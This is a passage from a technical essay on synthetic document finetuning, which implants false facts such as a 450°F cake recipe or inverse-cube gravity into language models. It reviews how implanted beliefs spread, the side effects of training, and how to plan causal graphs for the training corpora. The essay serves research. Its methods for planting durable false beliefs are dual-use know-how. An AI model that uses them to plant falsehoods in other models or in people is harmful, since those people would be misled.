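Success on the single steps accounts for most of this result, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that causes help a change to propagate. If two steps each succeeded independently at the rates in the table, the models would answer the whole question correctly about 14%, 73%, 50% and 80% of the time, which is roughly what happened. The story made the models much more willing to state the new fact, but there is little sign that it made them better at drawing conclusions from it.

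When asked why the new fact holds, the trained models gave the reason from the story for 66% to 87% of successful counterfactual edits. A universe context with a good point of divergence should similarly help a model answer an opponent who asks for causes. Training on examples of multi-step questions also raised accuracy on whole questions from 67.0% to 79.3% for Llama, but only from 75.3% to 77.3% for Qwen.

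### Beliefs next to an implanted one

Only one experiment has looked inside SDF models to see whether they infer the consequences that a list of changes would otherwise have to supply. The researcher drew up 20 "downstream beliefs" for each of three false facts and trained two Llama 3 models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, on those facts. The facts were the cake recipe, the discovery of a new dwarf planet in 2024, and the claim that the results of calculations depend on where one performs them.

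The study took its measurements with a linear probe. The probe's direction is the average activation on true statements about Spanish and English vocabulary minus the average on false ones. For any new statement, the probe gives a number between 0 and 1, which the study treats as the probability the model assigns to the statement being true.

| False fact | Model | Target before | Change in target | Change in downstream beliefs |
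|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake recipe | 3B | 0.27 | +0.53 | +0.27 |
| Cake recipe | 8B | 0.09 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| Dwarf planet | 3B | 0.94 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Dwarf planet | 8B | 0.85 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Calculations | 3B | 0.68 | +0.21 | +0.10 |
| Calculations | 8B | 0.40 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

To judge these numbers, we need to know how much a downstream belief D ought to move when the target T becomes more probable. If the model's view of how D depends on T stays the same, the laws of probability give

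```
change in P(D)  =  change in P(T) × [ P(D given T) − P(D given not T) ]
```

For the cake recipe, the smaller model's downstream beliefs rose by 0.27, about half the 0.53 rise in its belief in the target fact. That is the correct amount if the downstream statements are, on average, 50 percentage points more likely with the target fact than without it. By the same standard, the larger model's downstream beliefs should have risen by about 0.19, but they didn't rise at all. The dwarf planet provides little evidence, because both models already gave its discovery a high probability before training, which left little room for an increase.

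The smaller model's results don't show that it reasons better, because some of the apparent propagation was probably a general drift towards calling statements about the subject true. Its beliefs about unrelated control statements, such as one about whether sloths can hold their breath longer than dolphins, also changed, while the larger model's mostly didn't. The study also measured the negation of each downstream belief. For cakes in the smaller model, the average probability of the downstream statements rose from 0.48 to 0.75, but the average for their negations fell only from 0.40 to 0.34. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but these averages add up to 0.88 before training and 1.09 after.

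The larger model may also have propagated less because it didn't firmly believe the cake recipe. After training, the probe gave the recipe a probability of only 0.47, so by this measure the model didn't yet believe it. In the same model, the claim about calculations reached 0.94, and the downstream beliefs moved by 0.16. These results fit the idea that a belief has to be firm before it affects related beliefs, but they cover only two facts, with 20 statements each.

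Slocum and colleagues used a much larger Llama model, and their implanted facts did influence answers to related questions. But their documents came from long universe contexts, which may already have stated some of the consequences they tested. To measure inference alone, a tester would have to search the corpus for each consequence and ask only about those that never appear.

### Arrows without chains

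A causal graph with ten arrows can imply many longer chains of cause and effect. If a model joined the arrows by itself, the writer could cover each arrow once and skip the chains. *Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* (2026) comes close to testing this. The researchers invented a world from a causal graph of true-or-false variables, described observations from it in text, and finetuned language models on the text. The models learned the individual mechanisms and could handle circumstances that were rare in training, provided they had seen a few examples. But they struggled to combine mechanisms into causal chains that the training text had not shown, and to apply what they had learned in one type of task to another.

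This agrees with Yang and colleagues' assumption that a model infers no connections beyond those it reads. It is another reason to write some documents that cover a whole chain, such as from hotter ovens to repair bills to higher cake prices.

Models can have difficulty combining a new premise with old knowledge even when the premise is in the prompt. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, told models to assume that one event causes another, then asked whether a further effect would follow. GPT-4o and GPT-5 did well when the assumption agreed with their existing knowledge. When it added something new, such as rain causing a boy named Timmy to eat vegetables, they were right 60% to 75% of the time without special training. When it contradicted their knowledge, they scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Both models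 have since been succeeded by much stronger ones, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Some of the contradictory questions are also less clear than they look. In one, the model must assume that excessive rain makes deserts expand, then answer whether rain promotes the growth of cacti. The expected answer is yes, because deserts have cacti. But the assumption adds an arrow without specifying whether the old ones remain, and in the real world too much rain rots a cactus. A model that answers no may have kept that old arrow, which nothing in the question removes. A universe context can leave the same gap if it states a new effect without specifying what happens to the old one.

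Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts, where no such ambiguity arises. They then finetuned the models on questions that begin with a false premise, which was sometimes relevant ("If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?") and sometimes not (placing New York in Canada before asking about the Eiffel Tower). The models quickly learned the shortcut of repeating the place named in the premise. They never became good at ignoring irrelevant premises, although these made up a third of the training examples. Finetuning on a new answer format that contradicted nothing worked perfectly, so ordinary forgetting doesn't explain the failure. When the researchers mixed the counterfactual questions into the original training instead, the models got nearly all of them right.

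The subject of the documents may matter too. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that SDF on documents about factory farming, insecure work and excessive medical diagnosis changed a model's attitude in answers to directly related questions, but not its answers to loosely related questions or its behaviour on practical tasks. Training on political conversations did change behaviour on a practical task that measured gender bias. Slocum and colleagues had more success with practical tasks, but their tasks, such as writing control software for an oven, were closely related to the implanted fact.

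Together, these results favour a long list of changes. Models sometimes infer consequences that the documents omit, especially ones close to the implanted fact, but nobody can yet predict reliably which ones. Stating an important consequence outright avoids having to predict whether a model will infer it.

### Where the change should stop

Training can also change things that no arrow in the causal model reaches. The most visible side effect is that the model keeps bringing up the implanted subject. Slocum and colleagues reduced this with their web pages and document tags. When Sutradhar and Roger trained on documents alone, their model also drifted from its normal behaviour, so they added ordinary requests with the original model's answers. In some of these, the system prompt contained a false fact unrelated to the request, so the model could learn to leave the fact out of its answer.

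A less obvious side effect is that SDF can weaken a model's general ability to tell real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether each of 24 real and 24 fictional things was real or fictional, and recorded the probability of the answer "real". The fictional things were either famous, like Hogwarts, or newly invented, like a substance called orrenite. The difference between the two groups' average probabilities is 1 for perfect separation and 0 for none. Ordinary SDF on a single fact reduced this difference, while their prompt-conditioned method preserved most of it. One possible reason is that an SDF corpus presents thousands of invented people, companies and studies as real. The prompt-conditioned model is also trained on such documents, but always after a tag, and its training also includes true facts and ordinary requests.

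The probing study found something similar with plain statements such as "The Great Wall of China is in China." In the 8-billion-parameter model, the gap between the average probabilities of true and false statements was 0.88 before training. It shrank to 0.78 after training on the cake recipe, 0.73 after the dwarf planet and 0.67 after the claim about calculations. Training on two sets of ordinary conversations left the gap almost unchanged, so the false content seems to be the cause. But training on a set of mathematical reasoning lowered it to 0.75, so a change of subject matter might be enough. The three false corpora also differed in size, with 40,000, 60,000 and 80,000 documents respectively, so the amount of training could explain why their effects differed.

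The effect of SDF on a model's general ability seems to depend on the model and the training. Sutradhar and Roger found no clear loss on three standard benchmarks of knowledge, science and arithmetic. Apollo, which trained other models and often used fewer safeguards, found lower scores on tests of knowledge and of following instructions. Some of its models also lost the ability to end an answer properly and continued into random text. This happened in 2% to 10% of responses from one open model, gpt-oss-120b, and almost never with another, Kimi K2.5. Other editing methods can do much more damage. In Li and colleagues' experiments, making 90 edits at once with a rival method cut Qwen's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 72% to 39%, while CODE left it about the same.

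Apollo had left out the safeguards because its models had the opposite problem. They learned a fact but didn't use it when a task called for it. Apollo dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web pages too, so that models would recall the implanted knowledge more readily. Putting the actual test prompts at the start of the training documents worked best, but some models then began to write like web pages and became poor assistants, so Apollo largely gave it up. These measures raise or lower the fact's influence everywhere at once, so they can't make a model use 450°F when it plans a bakery's repairs but not when somebody asks about lasagne.

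Questions about the variables that a causal graph leaves unmarked make good controls. The most useful controls closely resemble the training documents, because a change is most likely to spread by mistake to similar material. For example, the right temperature for lasagne is a harder control than the price of eggs.

The same variables can go into the documents. A café handbook might list baking temperatures of 450°F for cakes and 350°F for lasagne, and include a budget for replacing heating elements more often. Ordinary web pages reinforce a model's general knowledge, but few show exactly where the false fact stops applying. No published SDF experiment compares a corpus that marks such boundaries with one that doesn't.

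## Drawing a causal graph for a real-world fact

A list of changes can include only what the causal graph contains, so a graph with gaps produces a list with gaps. The ten-variable cake graph came from ordinary knowledge of kitchens, and it is easy to find something it leaves out. A hotter oven is more likely to set light to baking paper or spilled fat, which means more fires and more claims on insurance. The graph needs two more arrows:

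```
recommended temperature  -->  kitchen fires
kitchen fires            -->  insurance claims
```

Without them, a writer who follows every arrow forwards never reaches insurance, and the corpus probably never mentions it. Suppose a tester tells the trained model that a bread bakery with its ovens at 450°F pays $3,000 a year for fire insurance, and asks what a cake shop of the same size should pay. If the model believes the target fact, it should quote about the same price. If it still has its old knowledge here, it will probably quote less and explain that cakes bake at a gentler 350°F. The tester can then use that answer against the model in a debate, without having asked how hot a cake oven should be.

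No check based on the same graph would reveal this gap, so the writer needs a better graph, which could come from four sources:

| Source | Where the arrows come from | How it could miss the insurance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | The judgement of bakers or oven engineers | None of them has dealt with an insurer |
| Statistics | Patterns in measured data | The data don't record claims |
| Text | Causes that documents mention | Few documents connect cakes with fire insurance |
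| The model to be trained | Its answers to questions | It doesn't mention insurance unless asked |

### Experts and data

Experts often disagree about causes. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a graph of Alzheimer's disease based on the views of five specialists. Their graphs differed substantially, so the final one keeps only the arrows that at least two specialists drew. It has 11 variables and 19 arrows.

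That rule makes sense for a scientific study, but a corpus writer might do better to keep every arrow that anyone draws. The one expert who mentions insurance may be the only one who has ever filed a claim. An unnecessary arrow takes some time to check, but if a necessary one is missing, the corpus won't contradict part of the model's old knowledge.

The work also grows quickly with the number of variables. Another of the graphs, which covers the complications of COVID-19, has 63 variables and 138 arrows. Since 63 variables form 1,953 pairs, the experts also had to judge correctly that about 1,800 pairs have no arrow between them. For a graph of bus delays in Sweden, the experts listed some arrows that must exist and some that cannot, without trying to cover every pair.

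Statistical methods look for arrows in data instead, but data alone often can't determine an arrow's direction. Suppose that bakeries with hotter ovens also have more repairs. We can write the joint probability in two ways:

```
P(heat) × P(repairs | heat)  =  P(repairs) × P(heat | repairs)
```

The left side corresponds to a model in which heat causes repairs and the right side to one in which repairs cause heat, and both models fit the data equally well. With more variables, a program can use conditional independence to rule out some causal directions, but several graphs usually remain. There is also little data on a false target fact. Most bakers use about 350°F, so there are few records of what happens to cakes, ovens or insurance premiums at 450°F.

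### Causes reported in the news

A language model can also collect causes that people have already written about. In *Counterfactual Causal Inference in Natural Language with Large Language Models* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2024), a model read a news article and listed its variables, their values and the causal links between them. If the model judged that the article didn't fully explain a variable's value, it added a hidden variable as a further cause.

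Merging graphs from several articles requires matching variables that have different names, such as "crude prices" and "the cost of oil". The method converts each variable's description and its neighbours' descriptions into a list of numbers called an embedding, then groups variables with very similar embeddings. It ignores current values, because the price of oil is the same variable at $20 and at $60. It then either fuses each group into one variable that keeps all the arrows, or leaves the variables separate and gives them a hidden common cause. Fusing makes a simpler graph, but it can combine things that behave differently, as happened with the two kinds of cholesterol.

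The method computes counterfactuals in Pearl's three steps, using a language model in place of the equations. The model first estimates the hidden causes from their effects. The program then sets the chosen variables, and the model estimates each affected variable from its direct causes. In one example, the researchers took an article about Malaysia's stock market in 2020 and supposed that the pandemic had been mild and the government had not changed. The real index was about 1,281. GPT-4o estimated 1,580 for the counterfactual and Llama 3.1 estimated 1,500, but nobody can know what the index would have been. The researchers had the models rate the plausibility of their own results, but these ratings are weak evidence.

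CLadder, a set of artificial puzzles with three or four variables, served as a test with known answers. GPT-4o answered 52% correctly with graphs it had extracted itself and 61% with the true graphs, where guessing would score 50%. Its own graphs needed fewer than one correction on average, so most errors came from prediction. In one puzzle, either of two causes was enough for a high salary, but the model reasoned as if both were necessary. A corpus writer with a perfect graph would therefore still have to check what the writing model concludes from it, although GPT-4o is now an old model.

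*Causal Cartographer* (Gendron, Rožanec and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to 500 news events from 2020 related to oil prices. Before adding a variable, a language model agent searches the existing graph for the three most similar variables and everything within two links of them, and reuses one if it fits. The resulting graph has 975 variables and 1,337 links. Some of its causal chains draw on several articles, including one from biofuel demand to food prices. One flaw is that the graph depends on the order in which the agent reads the articles.

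The system obtains answers to counterfactual questions by treating each article as a separate world. About 37% of the variables appear in at least two articles. For example, two articles might both report an oil price but differ on whether producers had cut their output. A program starts from the first article, changes the output cut to match the second, and has a model predict the price. The answer is correct if it matches the price in the second article.

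This is a clever way to get real data, but it assumes that the chosen causes fully determine the price. If they don't, the prices may differ for a reason that neither article mentions. Gendron and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the full graph, which nobody can guarantee. On yes-or-no questions and questions about trends, following the graph was only slightly more accurate than an existing step-by-step prompting method, but it cut costs by up to 70%. With the model o3-mini, following the graph gave much better numerical answers to counterfactual questions but worse ones to ordinary questions.

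None of these tests shows how many real causes are missing from the graph. A graph extracted from recipes and baking blogs would surely connect oven temperature with burnt crusts, because writers mention that often. It would probably miss the connection between oven temperature and insurance claims, which matters mainly to insurers.

### Ways back to Hogwarts

A consistency check depends on which facts the trained model has learned, so it makes sense to query the model itself. Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) do this for knowledge editing in *ThinkEval*. In one example, they start from the fact that Harry Potter studied at Hogwarts. They ask the model where he studied, have it reason step by step, and split its answer into single facts, such as his membership of Gryffindor house. Each fact becomes a link in a graph and leads to further questions. People remove invented facts and add missing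 ones. The resulting graph includes chains of up to five links from Harry to Hogwarts.

The researchers call a fact "deep edited up to *n* steps" if nobody can deduce the original fact from the model's remaining knowledge in *n* steps or fewer. To measure how far an edit falls short of this, they turn each chain into a series of questions. For chain i, with nᵢ questions, let Rᵢ be the product of the probabilities that the model gives each original answer before the edit, and R′ᵢ the same product afterwards. Their measure of indirect fact recovery is

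```
IFR  =  Σ (R′ᵢ / Rᵢ) / √nᵢ   ÷   Σ 1 / √nᵢ
```

A score near 0 means the chains no longer lead to the old fact, and a score near 1 means they still lead to it about as well as before. Shorter chains count more toward the score.

An edit with AlphaEdit moved Harry to Ilvermorny, another school of magic, in Llama 3 8B. By the usual measure the edit succeeded completely, because the model now preferred Ilvermorny when asked directly. But someone could also ask indirectly, for instance by asking for Harry's house and then which school that house belongs to. Of the 100 chains of this kind, 80 still led to Hogwarts, and the recovery score was 0.78.

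An edit can get a low score by damaging facts that should stay true. For example, it can break a chain by making the model forget that Gryffindor belongs to Hogwarts, which should still be true if Harry went elsewhere. Across the whole benchmark, the editing method ROME scored 0.13 and AlphaEdit scored 0.51 on the same model, but ROME did more damage to surrounding facts. On a separate measure of how well those facts survived, where 1 means no loss, ROME scored 0.69 and AlphaEdit 0.89. The definition requires every chain to break but doesn't specify which link should change. Choosing a point of divergence identifies that link. If Harry had enrolled at Ilvermorny, his house would be different, but Gryffindor would still belong to Hogwarts.

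Many of these links aren't causal, so a causal graph won't contain every route. Gryffindor, for example, is part of Hogwarts by definition. In the cake example, British recipes often give oven settings as gas marks. A model trained to recommend 450°F might still recommend gas mark 4, which is 350°F, for a sponge cake. A causal graph has no arrow for this, because the two scales measure the same variable. The writer would have to make a separate list of other ways to state the target fact.

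A graph extracted from one model may also be wrong for another. The researchers used Llama 3 8B to extract the facts, but Qwen 2.5 7B, before any editing, answered only 81% of the resulting questions correctly. Qwen named the wrong singer when asked who Nicole Richie's husband was, but answered correctly when asked whether Joel Madden was married to her. A model's answers about the same fact can therefore depend on how the question is worded. Baser and colleagues consider complete graphs infeasible and don't aim for them. They chose to stop the Harry Potter graph at 100 chains.

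### Reciting causes and reading them

Many reports of language models' skill at finding causes rely on graphs that the models may have memorised. A popular one is Asia, a small teaching example about lung disease. Srivastava and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4 could reproduce all of its arrows from its name and a list of its variables. A language model method had an F1 score of 0.93 on Asia but only 0.54 on the newer Alzheimer's graph. F1 combines the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the model proposed. Starting a statistical search from the language model's graph raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67.

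Memorisation varies between graphs. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), gpt-5-nano reproduced nearly all of the Asia network from its name alone, but little or nothing of four other networks. *DMCD* (2026) reports no sign that its model had memorised the graphs in its tests.

A model's accuracy also depends on the graph's size and how familiar its subject is. According to *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026), Qwen3-32B scored 0.84 on Asia when it reasoned step by step, but 0.04 on munin1, a much larger medical network. It found about 30% of munin1's arrows, and only about 2% of the arrows it proposed were correct. Few people could do this well either, because the variables are specialised measurements. Still, a corpus writer should expect a large graph from a model to contain many false arrows and to miss real ones.

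A corpus writer often wants the model to recite causal facts, such as that heat burns crusts. Recitation becomes a problem when the model gives a familiar cause instead of relying on the text. Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, using short stories made from causal claims on the web. They asked GPT-4o whether one event in a story caused another, and compared its answers for stories that agreed with its existing beliefs and stories that didn't. One of the unusual stories linked stream bank erosion to higher prices.

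| How GPT-4o answered | Story agrees with its beliefs | Story conflicts with them |
|---|---|---|
| Directly | 90.9% | 52.1% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 89.2% | 57.6% |
| From a causal graph it had extracted | 97.9% | 93.2% |

In the last row, the model first wrote the story's causal graph, and the researchers took the answer from the graph without querying the model again. In a similar experiment with invented stories, showing the model both the graph and the story removed the benefit. The model also tended to treat events mentioned earlier as causes of later ones.

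This is a good reason to write the graph down, because a universe context about a false fact usually conflicts with what the writing model learned in training. It also suggests that a program should follow the arrows, since the model may revert to what it learned when it sees the full text again. However, these stories stated their causes explicitly. Extracting a graph can keep a model from overriding what is in a text, but it can't supply a consequence that the text leaves out.

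### Rewriting a story

Writing a corpus also requires the model to apply a change. *CoBe* (Raghavan, Hwang and colleagues) tests this with 2,377 very short scenarios. A model has to rewrite each one as if a certain event had been different, changing the consequences and leaving everything else alone. GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 52% and 56%, though newer models have since replaced all three.

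In one scenario, an astronomer has noticed that the sky stays clear whenever he plays classical music on the way to work. One night he drives in silence, and clouds hide a comet. When asked to rewrite the scenario as if he had played music, Gemini made the sky clear. It relied on an association, since music and clear skies went together in the text but neither caused the other. All the models were more likely to change something that should have stayed the same than to miss a consequence.

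A writing model could make the same mistake with cakes. Texts that mention ovens at 450°F are often about pizza or crusty bread, so the model might have cake bakers use pizza stones and trays of steaming water. This is another reason to name what must stay the same.

Some answers that the benchmark marks as errors may not be wrong. In another scenario, a high carbon content makes steel brittle, and the steel breaks in the forge. Asked to suppose that it hadn't broken, Claude lowered the carbon content. In the answer key, the steel is still brittle but doesn't break. Claude backtracked, which a corpus writer often needs to do when choosing a point of divergence, but the benchmark tests only reasoning about interventions.

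People also disagreed about the answers. Three experts judged 100 rewritten scenarios and were unanimous on only 65. The benchmark's automatic judge was stricter. The published error rates imply that it accepted 48 of the 100, while a majority of the experts accepted 67. The models may therefore be considerably better at this task than their scores suggest, but most of the experts still rejected a third of the answers.

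### Whose graph?

Even a perfect graph of the world might be the wrong one for planning a corpus, because the trained model may have false beliefs about causes. Suppose it believes that non-stick cake tins give off poisonous fumes at 450°F, when the coatings can withstand somewhat more heat. A true graph has no arrow from oven temperature to poisoning, so the corpus wouldn't mention fumes. If a tester then asked the model to criticise the 450°F recipe, it might reject the recipe as dangerous. One document about the safety of the tins could have prevented this, but the writer would have needed to know about the model's mistake.

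The opposite case is less urgent but still matters. If the model doesn't know that hotter ovens cause more fires, it won't raise that objection by itself, but an opponent in a debate might. A graph of the model's beliefs is enough for checks that rely only on its own reasoning, but checks that involve other people or models also need the true graph, and perhaps the opponents' false beliefs.

A graph extracted from training text is only a rough guide to the model's beliefs. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found that models reasoned no better about causal relations that appeared in their training data than about ones that didn't, although a few appearances may not be enough for a model to memorise a relation. Questioning the model is more direct, but its answers vary with the wording, and SDF may change them. A writer could word each question in several ways and ask them all again after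 training. This would still miss links that the model uses but never mentions.

### The case for doing without a graph

Given these difficulties, a writer might reasonably skip the graph and ask a strong model for a good universe context. The model's training data covers ovens, insurance and cake tins, and it can describe a changed world in prose without first deciding what counts as a variable. If the same model drew the graph, it would use the same knowledge, so both the description and the graph might leave out insurance. A graph could also make the writer too confident, since a diagram with 60 variables looks complete even when it isn't.

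Existing SDF results support this view. Consistency and directness helped most in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, and neither requires a graph. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 single-fact models for comparison, each on 10,000 documents. These models held up best under push-back, and the paper reports no use of graphs. For a plausible fact with few consequences, drawing a graph may not be worth the time.

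The argument is weaker for facts with many consequences. Omissions are hard to notice in prose, and a fluent model can write six convincing paragraphs about hotter ovens without mentioning fire. Asking it to list everything that depends on oven temperature, then everything that depends on each of those things, at least makes it consider one link at a time, though this may not find more consequences than brainstorming for the same amount of time.

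It takes less work to write the universe context first and then extract a graph from it. Before training, the writer can give the universe context to the model that will be trained and ask what seems wrong with it and what else would have to be different. If the model's answer includes fires or poisonous fumes and the graph has neither, the writer can add them to the universe context before generating 40,000 documents.

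## Facts whose consequences no causal graph settles

A writer who has forgotten insurance claims or poisonous fumes can add them to the graph, but that doesn't help if the target fact leaves open which world the graph should describe. In their critique of knowledge editing, Hase and colleagues list twelve open problems. Five concern what an edited model should believe, three concern benchmarks, and four concern whether language models have beliefs that can be edited.

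The mildest of the five is that the right answer depends on what the model believed before the edit. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the raven paradox. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that isn't black isn't a raven", so a green apple is evidence for it, which seems absurd. The puzzle goes away once we consider how many objects remain unobserved. If every raven so far was black, the apple proves the claim if it is the last object left, but is almost no evidence if billions remain. Two people with different beliefs about what remains can therefore rightly draw different conclusions from the same apple. Similarly, how far a model should revise its estimate of oven repairs depends on what it already believes about ovens. A writer can try to find out what the model believes, but in the cases below, even knowing all of it wouldn't determine the answer.

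### Which country?

Suppose the target fact is that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. Hase and colleagues point out that both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, so nobody can say what probability an edited model should give to Obama being American. An ordinary intervention is no use here. If we set "compatriots" to true and leave its causes alone, Obama is still only American and Trudeau is still only Canadian. The writer has to reason back to a cause, and there are several:

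| How they become compatriots | What the corpus has to change |
|---|---|
| Trudeau is American from birth, and not Canadian | Canadian politics from 2015, since members of its parliament must be citizens |
| Obama is Canadian from birth, and not American | American politics from 2008, since presidents must be citizens by birth |
| Obama moves to Canada after his presidency and becomes a citizen | News about Obama from 2017 |

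On Lewis's similarity account, a conditional is true only if its consequent holds in all the closest worlds where its antecedent is true. If the first two worlds are equally close and closer than any other, it is true neither that Obama would have been Canadian nor that Trudeau would have been American. The rule of choosing the latest divergence that explains the target fact favours the third world, where the elections are unchanged. But someone who hears that the two men are compatriots would be unlikely to imagine that world.

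The problem is common because denying a fact rarely determines what replaces it. Hase and colleagues ask where the British prime minister would live if not at 10 Downing Street. Saying "Cakes aren't baked at 350°F" leaves the alternative just as open. The problem is worse for vague claims. Hase and colleagues give the example of the often repeated claim that half of Americans live "paycheck to paycheck", which can mean many things.

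A corpus writer can stipulate an answer, which is an advantage over editing one sentence at a time. Hase and colleagues complain that an edit such as "The Space Needle is in London" comes without a source or context. In a universe context, the writer can specify whether someone moved the tower, built it there originally or put up a replica. All the documents can then be consistent, and testers know which answers to expect.

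Stipulating also has costs. The model learns a more specific fact than the one the researcher chose, so an experiment on how models handle an open question is no longer possible. A correct answer about Obama's passport shows only that the model remembers the documents, not that it can infer consequences. And each added detail makes the whole story less probable:

```
P(target fact and detail)  =  P(target fact) × P(detail given target fact)
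```

If three independent details each have a one-in-three chance of being true, the full story is 27 times less probable than the target fact alone, a loss of about 1.4 bans in Good's units. Added detail may not make a model less likely to accept the fact, and Slocum and colleagues include it partly because they expect it to make a fact more believable. But each detail also gives a questioner another claim to check.

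### A year under inverse-cube gravity

Slocum and colleagues asked whether inverse-cube gravity would change the length of the year or whether some mechanism would preserve it, and the answer to that question is harder to stipulate.

The effective potential shows what would happen to the planets. It combines the pull of the Sun with the tendency of a planet's sideways motion to carry it away, and the planet's distance changes like the position of a ball rolling along the resulting curve. Let r be the distance from the Sun, m the planet's mass, L its angular momentum (a measure of its sideways motion), and k and c the strengths of the pull under the two laws. Then

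```
inverse square:   V(r) = L²/(2mr²) − k/r
inverse cube:     V(r) = L²/(2mr²) − c/(2r²)  =  (L²/m − c) / (2r²)
```

Under the real law, the first term dominates close to the Sun and the second dominates far away. The curve therefore has a dip at some distance in between, and a planet nudged away from the dip moves back towards it. Under the inverse-cube law, both terms have the same shape, so there is no dip. The curve slopes down either away from the Sun or towards it at every distance, depending on which term is larger. If the terms cancel exactly, the curve is flat, and a planet can circle the Sun until the slightest disturbance sends it in or out.

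The drift would be fast. Suppose the Sun's pull on the Earth had its present strength at our present distance. If the Earth moved 1% faster than a circular orbit requires, it would be twice as far from the Sun within two years. If it moved 1% slower, it would fall into the Sun in less than fourteen months.

The length of the year depends on the strength of the new force, which the target fact doesn't specify. The familiar constant G can't supply it, because an inverse-cube law needs a constant with different units. The writer could choose the constant to match either of two familiar facts:

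| What the constant preserves | Year, for a circular orbit at our present distance | Weight on the ground |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun's present pull on the Earth | The same | About 23,000 times as great |
| Our present weight | About 153 years | The same |

These figures treat the Earth's mass as if it were all at the centre. No constant preserves both, and even in the first row, a year on Mars would last 2.3 Earth years instead of 1.9.

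A preserving mechanism would need to keep every planet on its present path. The total force on the planets would then still have to follow an inverse-square law, and any astronomer in the imagined world who measured it would find the real law again.

A causal graph can't settle what would change if the exponent in the law of gravity were 3 instead of 2, because the graph is the same in both worlds. Mass and distance affect force, and force affects motion, whatever the exponent is. A writer could add the exponent as a variable and set it to 3, but that variable would need arrows to the motion of everything with mass. The writer would then have to mark almost every variable as changed, and the list of changes would have no end.

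One option is to choose a narrower target fact. The inverse-cube law might hold only at distances below a hundredth of a millimetre, where physicists have hardly been able to test gravity, and the planets would then keep their present orbits. Another option is to leave the law of gravity unchanged and have scientists in the imagined world believe in an inverse-cube law. Such a belief would have ordinary historical causes, but the documents would have to explain why no astronomer has noticed the mistake. In both cases, the model would learn something other than the original target fact.

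### Links that are not causes

Some links between facts aren't causal. A temperature of 450°F is the same as about 232°C, but neither reading causes the other. If a writer draws an arrow from Fahrenheit to Celsius anyway, an intervention that sets the Celsius reading to 177°C cuts that arrow, and the graph then allows an oven to be at 450°F and 177°C at once.

The operation do() assumes that we can set any combination of variables independently. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) explains that this assumption fails for units of measurement, parts and wholes, mathematical relationships, and large-scale descriptions of small-scale things, such as the temperature of a gas and the motion of its molecules. The paper adds a set of constraints to the usual equations and allows only states that satisfy both.

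In one of their examples, the weather determines the temperature in Celsius, a constraint ties Celsius to Fahrenheit, and a vulnerable patient gets heatstroke at 40°C or above. The temperature is 35°C, or 95°F. If we set the Celsius variable to 40, the constraint raises Fahrenheit to 104 and the patient gets heatstroke. But if we set Fahrenheit to 104, the equation for Celsius still gives 35, and no state satisfies the constraint. We first have to disconnect Celsius from its equation, so that only the constraint determines it. Celsius then becomes 40, and the patient gets heatstroke.

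A program that automates the planning has to check that at least one state is possible before it checks whether a consequence holds in every possible state. If no state is possible, then "the patient gets heatstroke in every possible state" and "the patient stays well in every possible state" are both true, and a program that checks only the consequence would approve an impossible plan.

A mixed graph for cakes might look like this:

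```
arrows:        batter chemistry  -->  oven setting in °F  -->  baking time, oven wear
constraints:   °C = (°F − 32) / 1.8
               gas mark 8 = 450°F
```

With the constraints, the writer would catch a British recipe that still recommends gas mark 4. The writer can also sort plans by their number of solutions. If there is exactly one, the writer can put it in the universe context. If there are several, the writer has to stipulate more, and if there are none, the divergence is in the wrong place. Beckers and colleagues prove that disconnecting a variable amounts to trying every value it could take, so a program can sort the plans if the model is small.

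The counterfactual in which Obama and Trudeau are compatriots has several solutions. Suppose that each man has one nationality and a constraint requires the two to match. Disconnecting Obama's nationality makes him Canadian, and disconnecting Trudeau's makes him American. Disconnecting both allows any country, an ambiguous intervention of the kind Spirtes and Scheines described for total cholesterol. The model shows these options but doesn't determine which one to use.

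Two other target facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted raise problems about how parts fit into wholes. In one, New Zealand has a third main island of 47,000 square kilometres between the North Island and the South Island. The real strait is only about 22 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and a roughly square island of that size would be over 200 kilometres across, so at least one of the other islands has to move or shrink. The national area and population also have to equal the sum of the parts. No cause connects these numbers, but every atlas in the imagined world has to be consistent with them.

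The other is the Kansas abortion referendum. Records of one event have to agree with each other, and the county totals have to add up to the state total. The universe context mentions high opposition turnout in "Camden County", but Kansas has no county of that name. The model repeated the invented county in its answers, as did its opponent in the printed debate. A causal graph of the campaign would have missed this mistake, but requiring every county to be on the official list would have caught it.

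The most extreme target fact is that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. This contradicts the rules of addition, so there is no world to describe. Hase and colleagues suggest that we might reasonably excuse any belief revision method from handling a claim like 2 + 2 = 5. A writer can only substitute a possible claim, such as that the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter is different on curved ground.

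### Consequences without end

Even a possible world may have more consequences than anyone can list. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described this difficulty in 1969 as the frame problem, while trying to make programs reason in formal logic. A logical description of an action has to state what the action changes and what it leaves alone, since logic alone doesn't imply that painting a block leaves it in the same place. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a program might need nearly 100,000 statements about what stays the same.

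Each missing arrow in a causal graph rules out a direct effect between two of its variables. The ten-variable cake graph has 12 arrows among 45 pairs of variables, so it rules out direct effects between the other 33 pairs. But it doesn't cover variables that nobody drew, and someone still has to decide which variables are relevant.

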